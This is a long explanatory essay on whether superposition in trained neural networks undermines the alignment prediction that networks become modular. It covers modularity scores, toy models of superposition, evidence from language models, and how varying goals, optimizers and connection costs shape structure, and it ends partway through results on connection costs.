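# Superposition and the prediction that trained networks become modular

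## What modularity and superposition are, and why they seem to conflict

A system is modular if it divides into parts that each do one job and interact much more within themselves than with the rest. In an animal, for example, the lungs, gut and muscles do different work and connect at a limited number of points. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them, predict that artificial neural networks will also become modular when the tasks they learn have separable parts. Superposition looks like evidence against this prediction. In superposition, a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons, so many properties share the same neurons. If unrelated jobs share neurons, it is hard to see how the network could divide into parts with one job each. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*,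 Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) say it is widely believed that such networks have no modular organisation. They reject this view, and much of the dispute is about what counts as a part.

### Neurons, weights and directions

An artificial neural network is a calculation arranged in layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum to get its activation. One common choice of function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce the network's error on a set of examples. Any division of labour among the neurons results from training, because nobody assigns them jobs.

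A layer's activations on one input form a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. For a layer of two neurons, this activation space is a plane. Moving along one of the plane's axes changes only one neuron's activation, while moving in a slanted direction changes both. A layer of a thousand neurons has a thousand-dimensional activation space, which has room for at most a thousand directions at right angles to each other. A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat slice through the origin of such a space.

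### Scoring a division into modules

The definition of a module leaves open whether its parts are neurons, directions, weights or something else, so a statement about modularity means little until someone names the parts. Neurons are the usual choice. The usual measure comes from the general study of networks, where Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced it in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. They treated a network as a graph, a set of points with edges between them, and wanted to know how good a proposed division of the points into groups was. Their score is the fraction of edges that fall inside the groups, minus the fraction that would fall there by chance if the edges ignored the groups:

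Q = Σᵢ (eᵢᵢ − aᵢ²)

Here eᵢᵢ is the fraction of all edges with both ends in group i, and aᵢ is the fraction of all edge ends that lie in group i.

Suppose eight neurons form two groups of four, with an edge between every pair inside a group and none between the groups. There are twelve edges, half of them in each group, so Q = 2 × (½ − ¼) = 0.5. If every neuron is instead connected to every other, the graph has 28 edges, and the same twelve, or 43 per cent, lie inside the groups. The share expected by chance is 50 per cent, so Q falls to about −0.07. The best grouping for this second graph puts all eight neurons in a single group, which scores 0. *The parameterised complexity of computing the maximum modularity of a graph* (2018) gives the general maximum as 0 for a graph with an edge between every pair of points, and 1 − 1/c for c separate, fully connected groups of equal size. Newman and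 Girvan found that, in practice, networks with clear groups tend to score between 0.3 and 0.7.

In two neighbouring layers of the standard kind, every neuron in one connects to every neuron in the other. The highest possible Q for such a graph is 0, and *On graphs with modularity zero or near-zero* (2023) proves that, a few small cases aside, adding or removing a single edge makes the highest possible Q positive. Because the presence of connections is therefore uninformative, researchers count each connection by the size of its weight instead. Layering alone can also raise Q. Four equally wide layers, each fully connected to the next, reach Q = 1/6 if one group holds the first two layers and another holds the last two, whatever the network has learned. Researchers therefore need to compare a raw Q with the scores of similar networks whose connections are random.

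### The prediction and its history

The expectation that selection produces modules came into AI alignment from biology. In *Evolution of Modularity*, a post based on a chapter of Uri Alon's systems biology textbook, the alignment researcher John Wentworth described simulations in which circuits evolved a modular structure when their goals changed piece by piece. Alon explains modularity in living things similarly. A new environment may bring different food but the same air, or the reverse, and animals have evolved separate organs for eating and breathing. By contrast, the ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins, has a task that hardly varies, and it is not modular. The prediction is roughly that environments with separable parts select for networks with separable parts. Here, a selection pressure is anything in the task, the data or the training rule that makes some network structures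 more likely to result than others.

Wentworth made this one target of a wider programme on selection theorems. A selection theorem, as he uses the term, describes the kind of agent that a selection process, such as natural selection, machine-learning training or competition for profit, tends to produce across a broad class of environments. Existing theorems mostly concern behaviour. In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), Wentworth wrote that he was most interested in internal structure, particularly whether a selected agent has separate modules for its world model, its goals and its search among possible actions. He said he believed that large agents in sufficiently complex environments have such modules. There were experiments on the evolution of modularity, but he knew of no general theorem.

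The motive was to help people inspect a trained system and find any goals of its own that it might pursue. Wentworth regarded the lack of a robust way to do this as the main obstacle in that part of alignment, and he argued that we do not even know what kind of thing to look for. A theorem about internal structure would help us work that out.

Callum McDougall, Avery Griffin and Lucius Bushnaq studied modularity in 2022 at the AI Safety Camp, a research programme, with Wentworth as their mentor. *Selection Theorems* (McDougall, 2022) describes the project's two subjects as how to measure modularity and which factors select for it in learned systems. The group had noticed that people tend to explain a task by splitting it into subtasks, and hoped that a network which did the same would be easier to understand. They also suggested that if a system kept its goals in one module, engineers might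 freeze that module while the system was still weak and harmless, then train the rest to much greater ability. They offered this as a naive illustration and doubted that it would work.

### Doubts about the score

The project began with Q, though its members distrusted it from the start. Using it required choosing a procedure for turning a neural network into a weighted graph, and none of the procedures in use seemed clearly right to them. Weights are also a poor guide to communication. Two large connections can always cancel each other, so that nothing passes through them, and a score based on weights counts even the weights of neurons that never activate. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber had made the related point in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) that clusters of connections need not match any division of the network's functions. They looked instead for subsets of weights that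 carry out a particular function.

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, show that a network can have a fairly high Q with little or no division of labour. They built a network from two densely connected halves of 100 neurons each and showed each half a different handwritten digit. The network had to return one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. The only information the halves need to share is whether each digit is odd, which takes one bit per digit. They varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the halves that were present. For this design Q = ½ × (1 − p)/(1 + p), which runs from 0 when the halves are fully connected to 0.5 when they are separate. They used three measures of how far each half specialised in its own digit. At Q = 0.35, where roughly 18 per cent of the possible cross-connections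 are present, all three showed little or no specialisation. On two of them, specialisation began to rise only above Q = 0.49. These results come from one small task, so they can't fix a threshold for networks in general.

McDougall, Griffin and Bushnaq wanted to measure the information that parts of a network exchange. Mutual information, the obvious candidate, can be high even when the parts exchange nothing. It is the number of bits by which knowing one part's activations narrows down another's. Suppose a network counts the ducks in a picture and, in a separate calculation, the shadows. Ducks cast shadows, so the two counts are correlated and their mutual information is high. Subtracting the information that both parts get from the input does not help, because every activation is a fixed function of the input, so nothing would be left.

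To get around this, the group proposed running the network on its usual data while replacing neuron B's activation with values drawn from B's normal range but unrelated to the current input, then recording how neuron C responds. Any information about B found in C must then have come from B. A modularity score would compare the average amount of information exchanged between the two parts, over all ways of dividing the network in two, with the amount exchanged across the division where it is lowest. The group had checked the basic measure only on a coin-toss thought experiment, and expected the full procedure to require far too much computation for a real network.

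Bushnaq continued the search with Mendel and colleagues in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The paper starts from degeneracy, the fact that many different settings of the weights can compute the same function. It gives a heuristic argument that modular networks are likely to be more degenerate, and presents a method for finding modules based on that argument. By then, however, the project had raised a more basic doubt about whether neurons were the right units to group into modules. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, which suggests that the network's calculation may not be best described neuron by neuron, and the group considered defining modules as subspaces instead.

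### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) mention neurons in image-recognition networks that respond to curves or dogs' heads, and a direction in the internal representations of words that separates male from female. They admit that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily. In their working picture, each feature has a direction in activation space, and a layer's activations on an input are the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by how strongly that feature is present.

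If every feature's direction ran along an axis, each neuron would represent one feature. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, and Elhage and colleagues report that neurons matching a single clean feature seem to be rare in large language models. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular. This creates interference, the error that one feature causes in the reading of another. If the directions for "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" are 80 degrees apart, a French text with no dog in it registers about 0.17 (the cosine of 80 degrees) on the dog direction. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small trained networks, but the idea is older. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces its modern form to earlier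 work on word representations and connects it to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from fewer measurements than it has components.

Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves establish superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as requiring that feature directions overlap and that a single procedure can still read every feature back to a stated accuracy. The paper gives the example of two features that lie along the axes of a two-neuron layer and are both rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron is now polysemantic because it responds to both features, but there is no superposition because the directions are still perpendicular and neither feature interferes with the other. Reversing the rotation makes each neuron respond to only one feature again. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research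 on the internal workings of AI systems, also warns against inferring superposition from polysemantic neurons alone.

### The argument against modularity

The argument against the prediction has five premises, more than it first appears to need. In these premises, a circuit is a set of features together with the weights between them that carry out one computation.

1. Trained networks represent more features than they have neurons, so features share neurons.
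2. The sharing crosses from one job to another. Networks compute as well as store in this packed form, and circuits for unrelated jobs run through the same neurons.
3. The parts that make up a module, if there are modules, are neurons.
4. Circuits that share neurons interfere so strongly that they form one interacting mass, whatever parts one uses to describe them.
5. Ordinary training exerts the selection pressure on which the prediction relies.

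Therefore trained networks are not modular, and the prediction is false.

The argument needs only one of premises 3 and 4. If modules must consist of neurons, circuits that share neurons cannot belong to different modules, however little they interfere with each other. If interference is severe, building modules from other parts will not separate the circuits. Defending modularity therefore requires either denying that unrelated jobs share neurons, or showing both that modules can consist of something other than neurons and that interference is mild. Denying premise 5 does not make trained networks any more modular, but it means their lack of modularity does not count against the prediction, because the pressure was missing.

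Premise 1 does not imply premise 2. For example, a layer of four neurons could have one pair that carries five features, spread at equal angles around the plane of those two neurons, and another pair that carries five more in the same way. The layer then represents ten features in four dimensions, but each feature overlaps only with others in its own plane. If the two pairs do different jobs, the layer has both superposition and modules made of neurons. Shi and colleagues also review results in which computing a family of outputs takes more neurons than storing the same outputs, so evidence that a network stores features in superposition does not establish how it computes with them.

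Saha and colleagues dispute premise 3. They argue that the usual verdict conflates the claim that single neurons are not specialised with the claim that the network's computation is not modular. A rotation can spread two independent computations over every neuron in a layer while keeping each in its own subspace. This seems right but incomplete, because a rotation makes neurons polysemantic without making any directions overlap. When features outnumber dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable in any coordinates. Premise 4 concerns how much harm that overlap does, which has to be measured.

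### Sparse use, separability and grouping

Part of the confusion comes from the word "decomposable", which people apply to networks with any of three properties. Sparse use means that each input needs only a few of the network's parts. Separability means that removing or changing one part doesn't disturb what the others do. Grouping means that the parts form clusters, with dense interaction within each cluster and little between clusters.

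A system can have some of these properties (grouping, separability and sparse use) without the others. A telephone directory has sparse use and separability, since a caller looks up one entry and the printer can delete an entry without harming the rest. It has no grouping, because the entries do not interact. A factory with two busy halls joined by a single conveyor belt has grouping without separability, because the second hall stops when the first does. The properties also need different tests. Q measures grouping. The standard test of separability is the double dissociation, which Saha and colleagues borrow from neuroscience. In a double dissociation, removing part A harms task A but not task B, and removing part B harms task B but not task A. To test for sparse use, one counts how many parts matter on each input.

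Superposition relates to each of the three properties differently. It depends on sparse use, because inactive features cause no interference, and overlapping directions work only if few of a layer's features are active at once. Finding superposition in a network is therefore some evidence that the network uses its features sparsely. Interference can reduce separability, by an amount that may be large or negligible. Grouping among neurons fails if unrelated circuits run through the same neurons, but features, or pieces of the weights, may still fall into clusters.

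Which property matters depends on what one wants from the network. Sparse use and separability are enough for Elhage and colleagues, who want to reason about a model without holding all of it in mind. They are also enough for *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), which splits a network's weights into a sum of sparsely used pieces in order to study each in relative isolation. Wentworth's question requires a further property, because a system could consist of a million small, removable mechanisms and still have no boundary between its goals and its model of the world. For engineers to be able to find and freeze the goals, the mechanisms that make them up would have to interact mostly with one another.

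## How training packs more features than dimensions into a layer

The argument against modularity assumes that networks represent more features than they have neurons. This is hard to check in a large language model because nobody has a complete list of its features. Elhage and colleagues instead trained very small networks on artificial data whose features they had defined, so they had a complete list and could see from the weights how the trained networks represented those features.

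### The toy model

Each input is a list x of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is absent, with value 0, with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The data are sparse when S is high, so that any one input contains few features. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

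The weight matrix W has one column per feature, and this column is the feature's direction in the m-dimensional layer. Multiplying h by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, measures how far h points along each of these directions. The list b holds one adjustable bias per feature. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance Iᵢ that Elhage and colleagues assigned to each feature:

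L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The network can always give the m most important features perpendicular directions and leave out the rest. This is the best solution at any level of sparsity if there is no ReLU, but adding the ReLU makes the best solution depend on how sparse the data are.

Elhage and colleagues show this with five features of differing importance and a two-dimensional layer. When every feature was always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network dropped only the least important one and arranged the other four in two pairs, with the two in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

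In a regular pentagon, each feature overlaps by −0.81 with the two features farthest from it, and the ReLU turns the resulting negative readings into zeros. Each feature also overlaps by +0.31 with its two neighbours, and the ReLU alone does not remove these positive readings. The trained networks had slightly negative biases, which cut off small positive readings, and slightly longer feature vectors, which made up for the strength lost to the biases.

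### Two features in one dimension

A small example helps show why sparsity matters. Suppose two features are each present independently with probability p and have the value 1 when present. The layer has one dimension, so its activation h is a single number. The network can store the first feature as +1 and the second as −1, then read the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h).

| Features present | Probability | Stored number h | Features read back | Squared error |
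|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | neither | 0 |
| first only | p(1 − p) | +1 | first only | 0 |
| second only | p(1 − p) | −1 | second only | 0 |
| both | p² | 0 | neither | 2 |

Sharing fails only when both features are present and cancel out, so its average squared error is 2p². The alternative is to store one feature perfectly and drop the other. The best guess for the dropped feature is its average value, p, which leaves an average squared error of p(1 − p). Sharing has the lower error when 2p² < p(1 − p), which is true when p is below 1/3.

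The relative advantage of sharing grows quickly as features become rarer. At p = 0.1, the loss is 0.02 from sharing and 0.09 from dropping. At p = 0.01, the losses are 0.0002 and 0.0099, a ratio of about fifty. The loss from sharing falls faster because it depends on how often two features coincide, while the loss from dropping a feature depends on how often that one feature occurs.

The exact threshold depends on how well each option is tuned. Shi and colleagues work through the same example but have the network output 0 for the dropped feature. This gives a loss of p and moves the threshold to 1/2, though they note that outputting the mean would do better. If the sharing network can also adjust its bias and the length of its two directions, its loss falls to 2p²(1 − p)²/(p² + (1 − p)²), which is less than the p(1 − p) from outputting the mean at every p below 1/2. All these versions need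 the ReLU. Shi and colleagues calculate that a linear readout of h accounts for only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

The same reasoning extends to larger layers. Elhage and colleagues split the expected loss by the number of features present. As sparsity rises, inputs with at most one feature account for most of the loss, and a ReLU can remove much or all of the interference on those inputs. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The network recovers a feature exactly when it appears alone, but when all three are present with equal strength, they cancel, and no readout could distinguish this input from an empty one. Packing therefore works well on average but can fail completely on rare combinations of features.

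### Sharp transitions and fractions of a dimension

In training, the network either ignored each feature, packed it in with others or gave it a dimension to itself. Elhage and colleagues studied the boundaries between these outcomes by returning to the case of two features in one dimension. They varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and varied how sparse both were. The boundaries were sharp because the candidate solutions are different arrangements of the weights, each with its own loss. When a gradual change in the data gives a different arrangement the lowest loss, the best solution changes abruptly. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with freezing or boiling. The map of outcomes is specific to the model. Shi and colleagues cite an exact calculation for the version without biases, which found a further region at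 low sparsity where both features point the same way and the network confuses them.

Within the packed state there are degrees. Elhage and colleagues defined a feature's dimensionality as the share of a dimension that it gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the vector for feature i, ‖Wᵢ‖ is its length, and Ŵᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1. The sum adds up how much every feature, including i itself, overlaps with Ŵᵢ. A feature perpendicular to all others scores 1, each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2, each corner of a pentagon scores 2/5, and a feature the network ignores scores 0.

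Elhage and colleagues then trained networks to represent 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions. The features' scores clustered at a few fractions, which matched regular shapes such as pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. These shapes lay in mutually perpendicular subspaces, so features interfered only with others in their own shape. The researchers suspected that this regular geometry was partly specific to the toy model.

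Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain the three fates by how a network divides its limited dimensions among features. They define a feature's capacity as the share of a dimension it gets, with a formula equivalent to the one above. The capacities of all features add up to at most the number of dimensions. At the lowest loss, a little more capacity must bring the same benefit for every partly represented feature, since otherwise the network could lower the loss by moving capacity from one to another. A feature keeps a whole dimension if the benefit of more capacity is still above this common rate when it has the full dimension, and it gets no capacity if the benefit is below that rate even at zero.

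Whether any features end up in between depends on whether capacity has diminishing returns. Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network whose target is a weighted sum of the squares of its inputs. The answer turns on kurtosis, a measure of how much a quantity's variation comes from rare, large values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. At or below 3, every feature gets all or nothing. Above it, features share dimensions if their importance v lies in the range

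2λ/(k − 1) < v < λ

where k is the kurtosis and λ is the level of importance that earns a full dimension. Sparsity raises kurtosis. A feature that is present a tenth of the time, with normally distributed strength when present, has a kurtosis of 30, and the range then runs from about 0.07λ to λ. Making features rarer thus widens the range of features that share.

Scherlis and colleagues also proved that when features use all of a layer's capacity, they divide into blocks, and each feature interferes only with others in its block. Block size depends on the architecture. The small shapes in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues are such blocks, but the network with squared inputs always formed one large block. These blocks are not modules, because features that share a block often serve unrelated functions.

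### Which features share

So far the features have been independent, but in real data some occur together and others hardly ever do. In the two-feature example, if both features are present with probability q, storing them as +1 and −1 gives a loss of 2q. Features that never occur together can share a dimension without loss. At p = 0.4, sharing with the simple readout gives a loss of 0.32 if the features are independent, which is worse than the 0.24 from dropping one, but gives no loss if they never occur together.

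Elhage and colleagues found the corresponding pattern in training. Features that tended to occur together got perpendicular directions when the layer had enough dimensions. With fewer dimensions, their directions lay close together, and with fewer still, the network merged them into one direction that represented their combination. The features that interfered with each other were those that rarely occurred together, and they usually pointed in opposite directions.

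In one of their experiments, they trained a three-dimensional layer to represent six features, divided into two sets of three. The features in each set always appeared together. They suggest thinking of one set as features of animals (fur, ears and eyes) and the other as features of buildings (corners, windows and doors). Training often settled on three perpendicular axes, each carrying one feature from each set at opposite ends. Fur might share an axis with windows, for example. Each set then spans the whole layer, so no choice of neurons or subspaces could assign one part of the layer to animals and another to buildings.

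Sparse features pose a serious difficulty for the prediction that separable tasks produce separate modules. If parts of a task are needed at different times, their features rarely occur together. This separation might let a network keep the parts in different modules, but it also lets their features share neurons with little interference. Sparse use therefore creates a selection pressure against modules made of neurons, at least when a layer has fewer dimensions than features and training does not penalize connections.

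The difficulty is smaller when the parts of a task are separate but always in use. In Béna and Goodman's two-digit task, every input contained both digits. Similarly, an animal breathes while it digests. Features of two such jobs coincide constantly, so packing them together would cause frequent errors. The term "separable parts" covers both this case and the case where parts are rarely in use together, but the toy model predicts opposite arrangements for the two.

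In a larger network with two sets of correlated features, Elhage and colleagues found that the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular and that most of the overlap was between the sets. When only one set is active, its features barely interfere with one another, and the layer behaves almost as if it had no superposition. This suggests that two jobs can share every neuron with little interference if only one runs at a time.

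The basic toy model has no neurons in the ordinary sense. Its compressed layer applies no ReLU, so rotating all the feature directions together doesn't change what the network does. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a version with a ReLU on the compressed layer too, using ten features and five neurons. The features now lined up with neurons. When features were dense, many neurons each represented a single feature. As sparsity rose, neurons began to represent several, and some networks contained both kinds. This matches the trend in the basic model, but the evidence is weaker. These small networks were hard to train, so the team trained 1,000 for each setting and showed the best one. The task also gives the network no use for the extra ReLU, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a network has to compute with packed features.

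### Superposition in real language models

The largest set of measurements on this point comes from *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025). To explain why the loss of language models falls so regularly as the models grow, they began with a slightly modified toy model and controlled its superposition through weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks every weight a little at each step. With strong decay, the network represented roughly as many features as it had dimensions and ignored the rest, which they call weak superposition. When they reversed the rule, so that it pushed each feature's vector towards length 1, the network represented all the features with overlaps, which they call strong superposition. The data were the same in both cases, so sparsity alone does not determine how much superposition a network uses.

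The loss depends on width m differently in the two regimes. Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the ignored features, and how fast it falls with width depends on how common those features are. Under strong superposition, the loss comes from overlaps between feature directions. When many directions share m dimensions, their typical overlap cannot be much smaller than 1/√m. With 1,000 dimensions, the typical overlap is about 0.03, which means the directions are about 88 degrees apart. The resulting squared error is proportional to 1/m, so the loss should be inversely proportional to width unless a few features are much more common than the rest.

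Liu and colleagues compared this with four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token, a word or piece of a word, as one feature. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, while the models have at most a few thousand dimensions (m). They examined the language-model head, the final matrix, which has one row per token and turns activations into token scores. In every model, all the rows had non-zero length, and the average squared overlap between rows was roughly 1/m, though the data were noisy. The part of the loss that depends on width fell as 1/m to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted power of 1. They concluded that language models are in strong superposition.

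Superposition in the head is hard to dispute, because tens of thousands of non-zero rows cannot all be perpendicular in a few thousand dimensions. But it is limited evidence that training favours superposition over dropping features, since the head has to score every token, whereas the toy model was free to drop a feature. Liu and colleagues suggest that the usual training loss favours non-zero rows even for unimportant tokens. An average squared overlap of 1/m is not evidence of careful packing either, because random directions in m dimensions have the same average. The loss exponent is more informative, but other mechanisms could produce it. Liu and colleagues cite a model in which loss is inversely proportional to width because many parts do the same job and their errors average out, although they think it applies mainly to networks with capacity to spare.

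In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues add that these measurements cover only the head, not the intermediate layers. Most of a model's computation happens in the intermediate layers, so they matter more for modularity, but the evidence there is less direct. The survey reports that Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found single neurons in the early layers of the Pythia models that responded to a particular compound word and also to unrelated phrases. A sum of three such neurons picked out one compound almost perfectly. Gurnee and colleagues took this as a sign of superposition but did not try to show that there were more features than neurons. They also found neurons in middle layers that responded to one recognisable context, such as French text. Disabling one such neuron raised the loss by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion.

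*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) provides further indirect evidence. It proves that two networks with identical features can have dissimilar raw activations, because each network packs the features along different directions. In pretrained vision and language models, Liu, Issa and colleagues found more similarity between estimated features than between raw activations. They describe this result as consistent with superposition, though it depends on how good the estimates are. Superposition may not occur in every kind of network. Shi and colleagues mention a study by Yıldırım (2026) of one layer of a forecasting model, which concluded that the model did not need superposition.

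A direct test would count the features that a single procedure can read back from a layer to a stated accuracy, then divide by the number of dimensions. A result above 1 would establish superposition for those features. Shi and colleagues found no report of this ratio for any trained network, because calculating it requires an independent list of the network's features. Researchers have extracted millions of candidate features from large models, but they choose the number of candidates in advance, so that number doesn't measure how many features the model represents. Researchers therefore have good reason to infer that intermediate layers hold more features than dimensions, but they don't know how many more.

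Researchers also don't know how much of the sharing in trained networks comes from a shortage of dimensions. Shi and colleagues review work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showing that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough for every feature to have its own. Random starting weights may favour the same neuron for several features, and training can preserve that overlap. If sharing arises by accident in this way, a weak pressure towards modules might undo it with little loss. But if it results from a shortage of dimensions, separating the jobs would mean giving up features, and the pressure would have to be strong enough to outweigh that loss.

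## What varying goals, connection costs and energy costs select for

Two tasks can share every neuron and still be separable, so a selection pressure can favour separability without favouring separate neurons. The best-studied pressures are goals that vary in a modular way, connection costs, and costs on neurons' energy use.

### The retina experiments

The best-known evidence that varying goals produce modules comes from Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon (2005). They evolved small networks that took input from an artificial retina, a grid four pixels wide and two high, on which certain patterns counted as objects. One goal was to report whether both the left and right halves contained an object, and the other was to report whether at least one half did. Both goals require recognising left objects and right objects, and they differ only in whether the two results are combined with "and" or "or".

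Kashtan and Alon got tangled networks when they kept the goal fixed. When they switched between the two goals every few cycles, the networks developed one module for each half of the retina and a small final part that combined the two answers. After a switch, only the final part had to change. Researchers use the term "modularly varying goals" for a sequence of goals that share subtasks and differ only in one subtask or in how the subtasks are combined. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later gave a mathematical model of the effect.

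In their project at the AI Safety Camp, McDougall, Griffin and Bushnaq tried to define what makes a change of goal modular. In their definition, a change from loss function L₁ to loss function L₂ is modular if a network N₁ that does well on L₁ and a network N₂ that does well on L₂ can have the same parameters (weights and biases) except in a single submodule. "Doing well" meant reaching the lowest possible loss in a network with many more parameters than it needs.

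The spare parameters mean that any change of goal can be called modular. For example, if a tenth of the parameters is enough for either goal, one can change that tenth and leave the idle nine-tenths alone. A reader raised this objection, and the group accepted it.

The definition requires only that a modular solution exists. The group argued that selection would find it because modular networks should adapt faster after each switch, so repeated switches should favour them. After a switch, the training process has to find new values for every parameter that must change, which may be almost all of them in a tangled network but only those of one submodule in a modular network. If that submodule contains a tenth of the parameters, the search covers a tenth as many dimensions.

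The group then tried to replicate the 2005 neural-network experiment and mostly failed. Their networks were not modular under either fixed or alternating goals, across a wide range of mutation rates, population sizes and selection strategies. They used a simpler rule for choosing which networks reproduce, so the replication was not exact.

One explanation they considered would weaken the original argument. If the same two goals keep alternating, selection may favour a non-modular network that happens to be tuned to that one switch and adapts even faster than a modular one. A better test would draw each new goal at random from a large set of goals that share the same subtasks, and never repeat one. The other explanation was that their search couldn't find the modular solutions. This seems more likely, because Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, also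 alternated goals on the retina task and did get modular networks, provided the goals changed quickly enough. The effect is probably real but sensitive to the details of the evolutionary procedure.

### Whether fast adaptation needs separate neurons

The speed argument depends on how many parameters must change. Plain gradient descent, the basic training rule, moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Under this rule, the parameters that must change need not be the weights of one group of neurons.

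Suppose a network has one parameter u for one job and one parameter v for another. After the goal changes, the loss is (u − 1)² + (v − 2)². The first job is unaffected, since u is already 1, but v is 0 and has to become 2. With a step size of 0.25, gradient descent moves v to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and doesn't change u.

The same network can be described with axes turned by 30 degrees, so that its parameters are p = 0.87u + 0.5v and q = −0.5u + 0.87v. The first step of gradient descent then changes (p, q) from (0.87, −0.5) to (1.37, 0.37). This is the same move as before, since u is still 1 and v is now 1. All later steps match too, so the network adapts just as fast even though each parameter now affects both jobs.

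*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) gives a short general proof that rotating the parameter space rotates every gradient descent step in the same way, because it rotates the gradient. The camp group's more careful version of the speed argument also holds after rotation. The group expected the time to adapt near a minimum to depend on the ratio of the steepest to the shallowest curvature of the loss, which they guessed might grow with the number of parameters D at a rate between √D and D. Rotation doesn't change these curvatures. So under gradient descent, the speed argument favours networks in which a change of goal requires movement in only a few directions and leaves the other jobs undisturbed, and this separability doesn't require separate neurons.

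This conclusion has a limit. The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating all the parameters of a real network usually gives a calculation that no network of the same design could perform. But where two weight matrices have no non-linear function between them, as in the basic toy model, rotating the dimension they share leaves the calculation unchanged. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, studies models of this kind, which depend on two matrices only through their product. Attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in the text, contain such a pair. The starting weights of these matrices are usually random with no preferred direction, so gradient descent is as likely to end at any rotated version of a solution as at the one whose jobs line up with the axes.

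Adam, the usual training rule for language models, instead divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the typical size of that parameter's gradient. Its first step therefore moves every parameter with a non-zero gradient up or down by the same amount, η. In the example with u and v, only v moves. With p and q, both parameters move by η, which changes v by 1.37η but also changes u by 0.37η, damaging a job that was already right. Keeping jobs in separate parameters can therefore be an advantage under Adam.

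*Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) shows that Adam is affected by rotating the parameters but not by reordering them. Singh showed the effect in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. He started with copies that computed the same function and differed only by a rotation of the dimension shared by two matrices in each attention head. The copies stayed indistinguishable under gradient descent. Under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of the two matrices differed by 56 per cent.

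The ordinary axes also suit Adam to some extent. When Maes and colleagues ran Adam in a randomly rotated parameter space, a small GPT-2 language model trained 16 per cent more slowly and an image-recognising transformer 96 per cent more slowly, while ResNet, an older image network, trained at nearly the same speed. Rotations that mixed only the weights entering the same neuron did not slow training, which might suggest that Adam benefits from keeping neurons distinct. But a rotation computed from the gradients, which does mix neurons, made GPT-2 train faster than on the ordinary axes. These experiments measured training speed, not modularity, so they don't show whether Adam pushes jobs into separate neurons, or how strongly.

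Evolution in the retina experiments also depends on the axes, because each mutation adds, removes or adjusts individual connections. If two jobs are spread over the same connections, almost any mutation affects both, and changing one job alone takes several coordinated mutations. Varying goals can therefore favour separate neurons in these simulations even if they don't under gradient descent.

Everything so far assumes that the jobs use perpendicular directions. In superposition the directions overlap, so adapting one job has side effects on others, which training has to repair after each switch of goals. Varying goals then favour less sharing, but only in proportion to the harm the side effects do.

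### Connection costs

Clune and colleagues focused on a different explanation, that modules are a by-product of reducing wiring. Connections in a brain take material to build and energy to run, and long ones delay signals. To test whether pressure to reduce wiring is enough to produce modules, they evolved networks on the retina task with a fixed goal, detecting an object on both sides. In 50 runs, selection depended only on performance. In another 50, selection also depended on the summed squared length of the connections a quarter of the time. Each run lasted 25,000 generations. To test adaptation, they took networks that performed perfectly and switched the goal to detecting an object on either side.

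| Result | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity, Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt to the new goal | 65 | 3 |

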